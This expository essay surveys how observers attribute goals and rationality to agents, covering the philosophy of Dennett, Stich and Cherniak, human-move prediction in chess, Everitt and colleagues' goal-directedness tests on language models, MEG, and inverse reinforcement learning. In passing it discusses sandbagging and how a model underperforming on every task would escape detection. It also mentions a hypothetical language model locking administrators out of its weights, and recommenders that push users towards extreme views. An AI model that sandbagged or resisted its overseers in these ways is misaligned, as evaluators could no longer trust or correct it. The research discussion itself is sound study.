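Stich describes an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he slipped while working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window, knew that its gravity was pulling on the craft, and forgot to allow for it. These are ordinary explanations that mention beliefs, but an ideally rational astronaut could not have made either mistake. Desires raise the same problem. Stich also describes Smith, who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but buys a bar and eats it. Smith wanted the chocolate, though on any plausible account he ought not to have wanted it.

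Excuses also depend on explanations of this kind. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that every engineer recognises as a danger sign, but nobody could have shown that they did until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We excuse Oscar because he didn't believe the equation, even though an ideal reasoner would have.

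### Dennett's replies

Dennett gave more than one answer, and Stich complains that he moved between them. On the stricter answer, we can't describe people in terms of beliefs where they aren't rational. When a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person missed some information or wanted something else, and in extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and turn to facts about how the person works. Stich thinks this misdescribes what we do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, we assume that he isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat.

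Dennett could say that being bad at sums is a fact about the boy's design, not a belief or desire. He comes close to this in a footnote that Stich quotes. He grants that we predict lapses, such as an opponent forgetting about our knight once we move the queen. But he says we do so from loose rules of thumb about human frailty, and that if such a rule were given rigorous support, predictions made from it would belong to the design stance or the physical stance.

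Stich also finds in Dennett's work an evolutionary argument that natural selection should favour creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, so departures from rationality should be rare. He replies that selection favours useful beliefs, even when they are false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything that looks similar will hold many false beliefs about food, but may live longer as a result.

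The more flexible approach starts with an ideal reasoner and adds particular weaknesses of memory or logic. We could then find out by experiment which description best predicts a given person. Dennett at first resisted this. He wrote that building a permitted amount of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that a game with no more than *k* illegal moves is legal. He later granted that we use much of what we have learned about people to correct our predictions, but insisted that these corrections are added to a normative framework. The ε-greedy and soft-optimal models likewise start with the optimal strategy and allow for deviations from it.

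In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his reply to Stich, Dennett declined to define rationality: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say" (quoted in Datteri 2026, *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*). He did rule out two definitions, perfect consistency and believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. The theory therefore no longer requires Oscar to believe the equation, but without a definition, an observer has no way to derive a prediction when common sense doesn't supply one. As Datteri points out, Dennett never ties rationality to classical decision theory, and even that would yield precise predictions only after someone specified the possible actions and how to score their consequences.

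Stich would rather drop the ideal. On his account, we ascribe a belief to someone by comparing them with ourselves. To say that she believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining." Familiar mistakes pose no problem for this account because we make them too, but very strange ones do. Suppose Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He has memorised the instruction and sees the light, but it doesn't occur to him to give the order. We look for a hidden motive because we can't imagine failing in that way. Stich's standard therefore works best for creatures like us and fails for exotic ones, which is awkward for anyone who wants to apply it to a machine.

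### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational something must be before it makes sense to credit it with beliefs and desires. He looks for a standard between perfect rationality and none at all. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he knew that the opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it.

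If having beliefs required no rationality, people would believe whatever they would assent to. The opponent could then have this desire and this belief and do nothing, so Holmes would have no reason to expect any particular action. If having beliefs instead required taking every action that seems appropriate given one's beliefs and desires, the opponent, who is sometimes forgetful, would have no beliefs, and Holmes would again have no basis for a prediction. Since we do predict people in this way, Cherniak concludes that we must be using a weaker condition, under which an agent attempts some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate. The agent must also not attempt too many inappropriate ones. Otherwise, a creature that acted at random would, given enough time, qualify as having any beliefs and desires.

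Even careful thinkers can't be perfectly rational, because their minds and time are limited. Cherniak calls this the "finitary predicament", and a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would still be in it. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether the conjecture follows from them, and nobody concludes that they don't really accept the axioms. Economists often compare perfect rationality with the perfectly elastic spheres in the theory of gases, a simplification that real cases approximate. Cherniak thinks that in many situations a better comparison is phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist, because when finding the best action is as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture, people can do no better than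 chance at choosing it. Trying to make every action the best one would even be irrational, since the time has better uses.

Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that the standard should depend on the psychology of the creature in question. We all have a rough theory of which inferences people find easy and when they are likely to put two beliefs together. Someone who believes "if I play the trumpet, the landlord will be angry" will almost certainly draw the conclusion if they think of this while playing, but may miss it if they have not connected the belief with what they are doing. Failing to make an inference that would take longer than the life of the universe does not count at all against having a belief.

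This answers Dennett's question, but it requires the observer to know more about the agent. The best move in a chess position is the same for every player, but the moves a particular player is likely to find depend on that player's memory and reasoning. An observer who has to study those is partly adopting the design stance.

Cherniak's idea also differs from the usual mathematical allowance for error. In a soft-optimal policy, mistakes become rarer the worse their consequences are, while on Cherniak's account they become rarer the easier the right answer is to work out. A serious mistake can be hard to spot, as when a chess move is disastrous for reasons that take ten moves to appear.

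### Attributing rationality to robots

To study whether people adopt the intentional stance towards robots, researchers often show participants pictures of a robot doing something and ask them to choose between a description that mentions mental states and one that does not. Datteri objects that the answers show only whether people attribute mental states, while the intentional stance also involves attributing rationality. A pedestrian may think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting anyone and still step back from the crossing, fearing that it might act irrationally. An experimenter who asked the pedestrian only about the car's desires would wrongly predict that the pedestrian would cross.

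An analyst can also treat a system as rational without attributing a mind to it. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis, which Datteri sets out in four steps. The analyst specifies the system's goal, models the environment as it appears to the system, makes minimal assumptions about how much the system can compute, and derives the best behaviour within those limits. For example, the analyst can attribute to a thermostat the goal of keeping the temperature within a range without claiming that it wants to do so.

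The prediction therefore depends on the limits the analyst assumes. Some of Anderson's commentators argued that nobody can identify those limits without considering the system's internal mechanisms. If they are right, instrumentalists cannot allow accurately for error while staying entirely neutral about those mechanisms.

### Predicting human chess moves

Online chess sites record millions of human decisions by players of known strength, so they are a good place to test how well the best move predicts the one actually played. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took games from Lichess and sorted them by the players' ratings into nine test sets, from 1100 to 1900. Each set had 10,000 games and roughly 500,000 positions. They discarded the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less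 than thirty seconds left.

One test used fifteen versions of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, each limited to a different search depth. The stronger versions, which search deeper, were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. This is evidence against the idea that a weak player is a strong player who looks fewer moves ahead, because a shallow version should then predict weak players best. The best version of Stockfish for predicting a mediocre player is therefore the strongest one available, even though it plays far better chess than that player.

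This result partly reflects the fact that a single guess is right most often when it names the most likely move, so it supports Dennett's advice to work out the best move less than it appears to. Suppose a player finds the best of four moves 40 percent of the time and plays each of the others 20 percent of the time. An engine that always names the best move predicts the player's move correctly 40 percent of the time. An engine that makes mistakes exactly as often as the player, but independently, is correct only 28 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.2), because its mistakes rarely match the player's.

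A soft-optimal policy does no better on this test, because in a single choice its most probable move is still the best move for any positive β. It does give more accurate probabilities than the optimal strategy, and MEG measures that accuracy. Predicting people's moves better than by always guessing the best move requires knowing which mistakes they make and in which positions.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built a predictor of this kind, called Maia. They used the network design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but trained it on human games. Maia predicts a move without searching through possible continuations. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, and each was most accurate for players near its own band. The predictions matched the human move between 46 percent and just over 52 percent of the time. Leela, an open-source counterpart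 of AlphaZero that is trained to win, predicted human moves better than the depth-limited Stockfish, but each version did about equally well at every skill level, so none captured a particular level. A separate network predicted whether a player was about to make a serious mistake and clearly outperformed the baselines, so human errors in chess are far from random.

A random guess among thirty legal moves would be right about 3 percent of the time. If the intentional stance narrows these to three, as Dennett suggested, a random guess among them would be right at most a third of the time.

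The later systems are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that covers all skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest successor, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022.

| System | Moves matched | Size of network (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
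| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |

Allie is a network trained on sequences of moves, much as a language model is trained on sequences of words. Unlike Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 take account of earlier moves in the game. Most of this history is unnecessary for finding the best move, which depends only on the current position and a few details such as castling rights and repetitions. But Monroe and colleagues point out that people form plans and reveal weaknesses, so their past moves may help to predict their next one.

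Knowing the players' clock times also helps predict their moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that is the same size as Maia-3 but also receives clock times. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were critically short of time. The comparison is partly unfair, because Maia-3's training left out moves made in time trouble. But shuffling the new network's clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points, so most of that advantage came from the clock.

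Individual players differ too. *Matilda* (2026) reports that tuning the original Maia to one player raised its rate of matching that player's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 of the player's games. A newer method needs only about 20 games.

None of the Maia networks computes a strategy for winning. They are trained to match human moves, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind those moves. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, Maia is a device description of chess players, and it predicts their moves more accurately than "they want to win" does. But like the device description of AlphaGo, it is far longer than a statement of the goal, and learning it took a vast record of games. The goal also applies to a player nobody has seen before. An observer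 of a new kind of AI system would have no record of millions of similar systems to learn from, and so would depend much more on the goal.

### Mistakes as limited planning

A model of limited planning still assumes that the system pursues the goal, and explains its mistakes by how far ahead it thinks. The depth-limited versions of Stockfish are a crude model of this kind, and they predicted people's moves badly. But a shallow engine differs from a person in other ways. It judges positions by an engine's rules and examines far more lines of play than anyone could. Using a fixed depth also implies that a player thinks equally far ahead in every position.

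Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas model agents whose planning can stop early or late. The observer uses an agent's behaviour to estimate both its goal and how much planning it does, which they call its "inference budget".

Suppose that cheese worth 10 lies four steps to a mouse's left, a crumb worth 1 lies two steps to its right, and the mouse has time to reach only one of them. A mouse that plans four steps ahead turns left, but one that plans only two steps ahead never considers the cheese and turns right. An observer who allows only for soft-optimal error with β = 1 expects a cheese-loving mouse to turn right about once in 8,100 trials, so if the mouse turns right every time, the observer will conclude that it prefers crumbs. An observer whose model limits planning to two steps would expect the same turns from a mouse that prefers cheese but can't plan far enough to reach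 it.

The observer can't tell from this maze alone which explanation is right. Moving the cheese to within two steps would settle it, because a short-sighted mouse would turn left, while one that prefers crumbs would still turn right. Without such a test, letting the observer choose how far ahead the mouse is assumed to plan is risky, because it adds another way to make the wrong goal fit.

The evidence from chess is mixed. Adding search to Allie raised its match rate by only 0.2 points, so explicit planning adds little once a network has learned from human games, though the network may already have learned to imitate the results of people's planning. Clock information helps much more when players are short of time. This fits the idea that players can plan less as their time runs out, but a network can learn how people play in a hurry without any model of planning.

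### Judging a system against its own abilities

People who sit down to a game of chess are nearly always trying to win. An observer can't take so much for granted with a language model, whose poor results may reflect either weak ability or weak pursuit of the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, tries to separate the two. It uses "goal-directedness" in a narrower sense than usual, for a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. The score is

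GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average reward, and R₀ is the average reward for random actions. R* is the highest average reward that any policy with the same relevant abilities could obtain. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 would show that the evaluators had underestimated its abilities.

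Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and random pairs average 16 cm. Two models both average 17 cm. One can measure blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm if it used this ability fully, so it scores (17 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or 0.56. The other measures badly and could not average more than 17 cm, so it scores 1. If both were compared with the optimal strategy, which always builds the 18 cm tower, they would each score 0.5.

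In the experiments, a model reasons in text and issues commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks. There are three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Everitt and colleagues set four main tasks and separately tested the abilities that each task requires.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower of two blocks, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
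| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting divisions |
| Plan and execute | Find a good division and build it, despite disruptions | The same three, and building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Plan and execute with unknown heights | All five |

The disruptions come from the environment, which replaces one action in five with a random one and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one in five of its replies.

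Measurements have a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height, and the model can take any number of them. With one measurement of each, a 9 cm block looks taller than a 10 cm block about 23 percent of the time. Averaging four measurements of each reduces this to about 7 percent. So a model with the goal of building the tallest tower has good reason to keep measuring.

To estimate R* for information gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task by adding a randomly drawn error to each block's true height, picking the two blocks that now looked tallest, and recording their true combined height. The average over 10,000 rounds is the estimate of R*. For cognitive effort, the simulation also uses the number of ways to divide the blocks into two towers that the model listed when repeatedly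 asked for another. Five blocks can be divided in fifteen ways, so a model that lists ten of them will include the best one about two-thirds of the time.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask thirty times for each number of blocks. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

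Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, too close to tell apart. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a suboptimal pair of towers. In another run, on a different task, the same model measured the two likeliest blocks four times each and built the best tower. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a requested arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when it was part of a larger one, which lowered their scores.

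Everitt and colleagues checked whether conversation length explained the drop, since language models can perform worse in longer conversations. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the main cause, though it did reduce Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some settings. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks. In a further test, a tower of fifteen blocks collapses and the model can rebuild it or give up. The ranking was mostly the same on this test, except that the Gemini models were out of order.

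*GDM paper*, a short online commentary, reports scores above 95 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and above 70 percent for GPT-4, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. Everitt and colleagues stress instead that no model got full marks on every task. But if the best models of early 2025 were already so close to the maximum, these tasks can show very little about whether later models are more goal-directed.

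Everitt and colleagues also tried changing a model's motivation through its instructions. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the information-gathering task and told it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. They report that even with encouragement, the model stayed far below what its abilities would allow. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the same model scored so close to the maximum on the same task that they could not say with certainty whether it fell short.

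The method only works for tasks that split into subtasks, and evaluators must be able to calculate from a model's performance on the subtasks how well it could do on the whole. Stacking blocks meets both conditions, but writing a persuasive report or running a business does not obviously do so. Everitt and colleagues hope that goal-directedness is stable enough for scores on convenient tasks to carry over to others. The consistent ranking is some support for this, though all the tasks involved blocks.

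The evaluators also have to assume that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model falls equally short of its ability on both, they will underestimate that ability and give the model a score near 1. The commentary suggests treating an unexpectedly low score as a warning of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. This might detect a model that underperforms only on the large tasks, but not one that also underperforms on the small ones.

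A low score is ambiguous too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be using its abilities poorly for building a tall tower but very well for building a fairly tall tower quickly. The score measures only how well its behaviour serves the goal in the instructions.

### Smaller sets of strategies

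The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes changing the standard of rationality to suit limited agents from keeping the standard and describing how agents fall short of it. Error models such as the soft-optimal policy keep the standard, while Everitt and colleagues change it. Their R* is still a maximum, but only over the policies that a system with given abilities could follow. In rational analysis, the analyst likewise derives the best behaviour within assumed limits.

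Cherniak goes further, since his agents need to take only some of the appropriate actions and never have to choose the best one. But an observer still judges each action by whether it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires, given its beliefs. Only Stich and the builders of Maia use no ideal at all, and both use other people as the reference instead.

Moving the optimum makes the attribution of a goal depend on which policies the observer includes in the set. If the set contains every possible policy, the standard is the ordinary optimal strategy, and a system that lacks the ability to achieve a goal will seem to lack the goal. If the set contains only the policy the system follows, R* equals R, and the system scores 1 for any goal on which it does better or worse than chance. The observer therefore needs evidence about the system's abilities that doesn't come from the behaviour the goal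 is supposed to explain.

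## When the optimal strategy does not identify a goal

Even when we know what a system can do, we may not be able to identify its goal from its behaviour. In the extreme case, every possible behaviour fits the goal equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard give three examples, all variations on the mouse that may or may not want cheese.

In one example, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally optimal, so an observer can't tell whether the mouse is looking for cheese or moving at random. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so staying still is its only strategy and therefore optimal. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

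MEG, which scores a goal by how much better a soft-optimal policy for it predicts behaviour than random choice does, is easy to compute here. Suppose the maze without cheese is a corridor with one turn. The mouse gets −1 for going without cheese, which happens either way. The soft-optimal policy therefore turns left with probability

exp(−β) / (exp(−β) + exp(−β)) = ½

whatever the value of β. Random choice also gives ½, so the score is ln ½ − ln ½ = 0, whether the mouse always turns left, always turns right or tosses a coin. The stone has only one action, which any policy predicts with certainty, so its score is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0.

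Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole and conclude that the answer depends on how we model the situation. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for a utility function it cannot affect, but their theorem applies only if the utility depends on nothing downstream of the system's decision. The mouse's turn affects its position, so the theorem may not apply if the analyst lets the utility depend on position. For a known goal, though, the score is 0 either way, because the proof relies on all policies having the same expected utility, which is also true here.

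Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They grant in a footnote that the mouse in the maze without cheese scores 0. But 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so they take a score of 0 to mean that all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese.

All behaviours get the same score when there is no cheese, but it doesn't follow that they are all directed at the cheese. A coin-tossing mouse scores 0 out of a possible 0.69 in the ordinary corridor, and 0 out of a possible 0 when the cheese is removed. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. This fits poorly with their interpretation of the theorem, that a system can *never* be goal-directed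 towards a utility function it cannot affect. The evidential reading is better, because a hungry mouse may search a maze thoroughly for cheese without knowing that there is none. An analyst who adopts this reading should report the highest attainable score next to the actual one.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method, which compares a system with what its own abilities allow, could in theory handle such cases. But here the system's reward (R), the reward for random actions (R₀) and the highest reward within its abilities (R*) are all equal. The score (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀) is therefore 0/0, which is undefined and doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

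### Goals that fit any behaviour

In the maze without cheese, the environment makes all outcomes equally good. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number has this effect in any environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, departing from it once and then returning to it never brings more reward than sticking to it. A constant reward meets this condition for every policy, because no departure changes the total reward.

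Lecture notes by Mario Martin add that a reward function and five times that reward function explain the same behaviour. This is harmless because both give the same order of preference, and MEG ignores such differences by design. The constant reward is not a problem for MEG either. It represents having no particular goal, which predicts nothing about behaviour, so it scores 0, lower than any goal that does predict something.

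Goals chosen to fit a system's behaviour cause more trouble. If the mouse that always turns left gets +1 for turning left and −1 for turning right, it is a perfect optimiser with a MEG of 0.69, as high as that of a mouse that always finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. For this reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They propose defining goals over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the states of the environment.

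Defining goals over states of the environment helps less than one might hope. A mouse that always turns left ends up at the left end, and its position is a state of the environment. If the analyst defines goals over positions, this mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the left end. It may have that goal because the left end is warmer, or it may just veer left because of a stiff leg. The score is the same in both cases, and the same problem arises wherever the state of the environment reflects what the system did.

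MacDermott and colleagues mention another option, penalising complex utility functions. A goal that lists the right action for each of a thousand situations would then score worse than "get the cheese". But "turn left" is about as short as a goal can be, so the penalty would not rule it out.

### Which variables, and how finely

The score therefore depends on what the analyst chooses to measure. The table shows how much this choice matters in the one-turn corridor, where the cheese is equally likely to be at either end. One of the mice goes to whichever end a light indicates, and the light is equally likely to indicate either end, regardless of where the cheese is.

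| What the mouse does | Variables the goal may depend on | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | Whether it gets the cheese | 0 |
| Always turns left | Which end it reaches | 0.69 |
| Follows the light | Whether it gets the cheese | 0 |
| Follows the light | Which end it reaches | 0 |
| Follows the light | Which end it reaches and what the light indicated | 0.69 |

The mouse that always follows the light reaches each end half the time, so a goal defined over positions alone does not help predict its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about systems that take instructions. The analyst can fully detect their goal-directedness only by including the instruction among the variables. If a system is strongly directed at something the analyst didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

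They also warn that the score may change with how finely the analyst divides a variable. Suppose a mouse in an open space always walks straight to the cheese. If the analyst records only whether it went left or right, the maximum score for one move is ln 2, or 0.69. If the analyst records eight compass directions, only one of which is best, the maximum for the same walk is ln 8, or 2.08, which is three times as high.

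Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar problem about goals. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now, and whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. More generally, they ask how we can distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under a certain number of minutes. They think this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals, and that such definitions are highly impractical.

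If two goals give the same utility to every outcome that a system's choices could lead to, no behavioural measure can distinguish them. In the original corridor, "cheese" and "this cheese" are two such goals. But an experiment can often separate them. If one end has cheddar and the other has brie, both turns are equally good for getting any cheese, so that goal scores 0, as with the black hole. If the mouse always chooses the cheddar, the goal of getting cheddar scores 0.69. If one end instead has brie and the other has nothing, and the mouse goes for the brie, "any cheese" scores 0.69 and "cheddar" scores 0. Neither goal explains both results, but "any cheese, preferably cheddar" does.

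We can therefore test for any one extra condition, but we can always think of another. An instrumentalist can accept this, because a distinction that never changes a prediction isn't worth drawing. But we don't know in advance which distinctions will matter. For Rajcic and Søgaard's language model that blocks administrators from its weights, it would matter a great deal whether its goal was to keep out only those administrators or everyone, and we couldn't find out by testing it with only those administrators present.

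### A mistake or a different goal

So far, we have assumed that the system pursues its goal without error. If it can make errors, the same action can look like a mistake in pursuit of one goal or a success in pursuit of another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates this with a hand of poker.

Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold, only the two remaining tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the better cards win the money. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she has the opposite goal in this hand, to lose, because she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him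 by letting him win big. In that case, she calls because she has concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

Now suppose that Bob turns over the two tens. Alice's call fits both accounts. She may have wanted money and acted on a false belief, or she may have wanted Bob to win, in which case her belief was true and she got what she wanted.

In practice, we would watch Alice play other hands. If she calls when she has seen that Bob's cards are weak, she presumably wants the money. But this inference assumes that when Alice knows the cards, she does what serves her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make a huge number of such assumptions when we judge other people. They prove that without any of them, even knowing what Alice would do in every possible situation would not reveal her goal.

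In their model, an agent consists of a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the pair (p, R) compatible with π. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Here are four compatible pairs for a mouse that always turns towards the cheese.

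| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | Getting the cheese |
| Takes the worst action | Avoiding the cheese |
| Turns towards the cheese whatever the goal | None, since all outcomes are equal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Turning towards the cheese, for its own sake |

All four produce the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the mouse for longer doesn't distinguish them. In the earlier example of a mouse that went for a nearby crumb, moving the cheese closer would show whether the mouse preferred crumbs or was short-sighted, but only because the observer has already narrowed the explanations to those two.

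MEG has a version of the same ambiguity. Suppose a mouse turns *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8. For the goal of getting the cheese, the best-fitting β is −0.69, and the soft-optimal policy matches the mouse exactly. Its score is 0.19, the same as for the mouse that turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8. It also scores 0.19 for the goal of avoiding the cheese, with a β of +0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance, which would record which way the mouse tends to go. To conclude that it dislikes cheese, we must also assume that it isn't repeatedly failing to get cheese it wants.

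Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not help identify the goal. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The planner that ignores its goal is only slightly longer, since it consists of the policy and an instruction to follow it regardless. An account of what a person really wants would be longer still, because it must also describe their biases. For example, when people have just been reminded of the last digits of their social security number, those digits affect what they will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to specify the difference.

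For example, the policy might take 1,000 bits to describe, the planner that ignores its goal 1,010, and the sensible account 1,200. If every extra bit halves the weight of an explanation, the planner that ignores its goal gets 2¹⁹⁰ times as much weight as the sensible account. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we also can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

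The argument has gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. They also argue only informally that the correct account must be longer than the degenerate ones.

If all the pairs predict the same behaviour, an instrumentalist can say that choosing between them makes no difference to predicting what the system will do if left alone. The choice does matter if we want to help someone, or to predict what they would do if they stopped making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could go wrong. Whatever policy the helper follows, the person's behaviour alone cannot rule out a reward function for which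 the helper's loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer for any reward function.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share what they call *normative assumptions*, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The formal measures make such assumptions too. An ε-greedy or soft-optimal model fixes the planner in advance, apart from one adjustable number, and this is how it escapes the theorem. The goal it finds is only as trustworthy as that choice. (If the assumed planner is slightly wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong too.)

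### Changing the environment

Another way to narrow down the possible goals is to intervene. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A score based only on what happens can miss this. If we treated the rock's size as a decision among ten sizes, only one of which blocked the pipe, its MEG for reducing the flow would be ln 10, or about 2.3, the highest possible.

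Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore choose right, but so will a mouse that always chooses right, wherever the cheese is likely to be.

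If the experimenters now make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.7. Given enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to left, while one that always goes right will not. Further interventions can show whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, then its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

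The same approach helps with Rajcic and Søgaard's examples. We can put cheese in the maze, or remove the black hole from one end of the corridor, and see whether the mouse changes its behaviour, whereas the stone will do nothing in either case.

Kenton and colleagues apply the idea to content recommenders, which might push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the recommender's policy would change if people reacted differently to what it showed them. It would if the developers fitted the user model to past clicks, as is common, because different reactions would produce different click data and so a different user model. They say that we can interpret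 such a recommender as influencing its users in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram of the system suggested that it was safe.

Methods that intervene on a system still need assumptions. To prove that their method correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals, Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent adopts an optimal policy after every change and doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason. A mouse that hated cheese but always chose the worst action for avoiding it would also switch when the ice changed. The method would correctly find that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but only the assumption of optimality rules out that the mouse is trying to avoid it.

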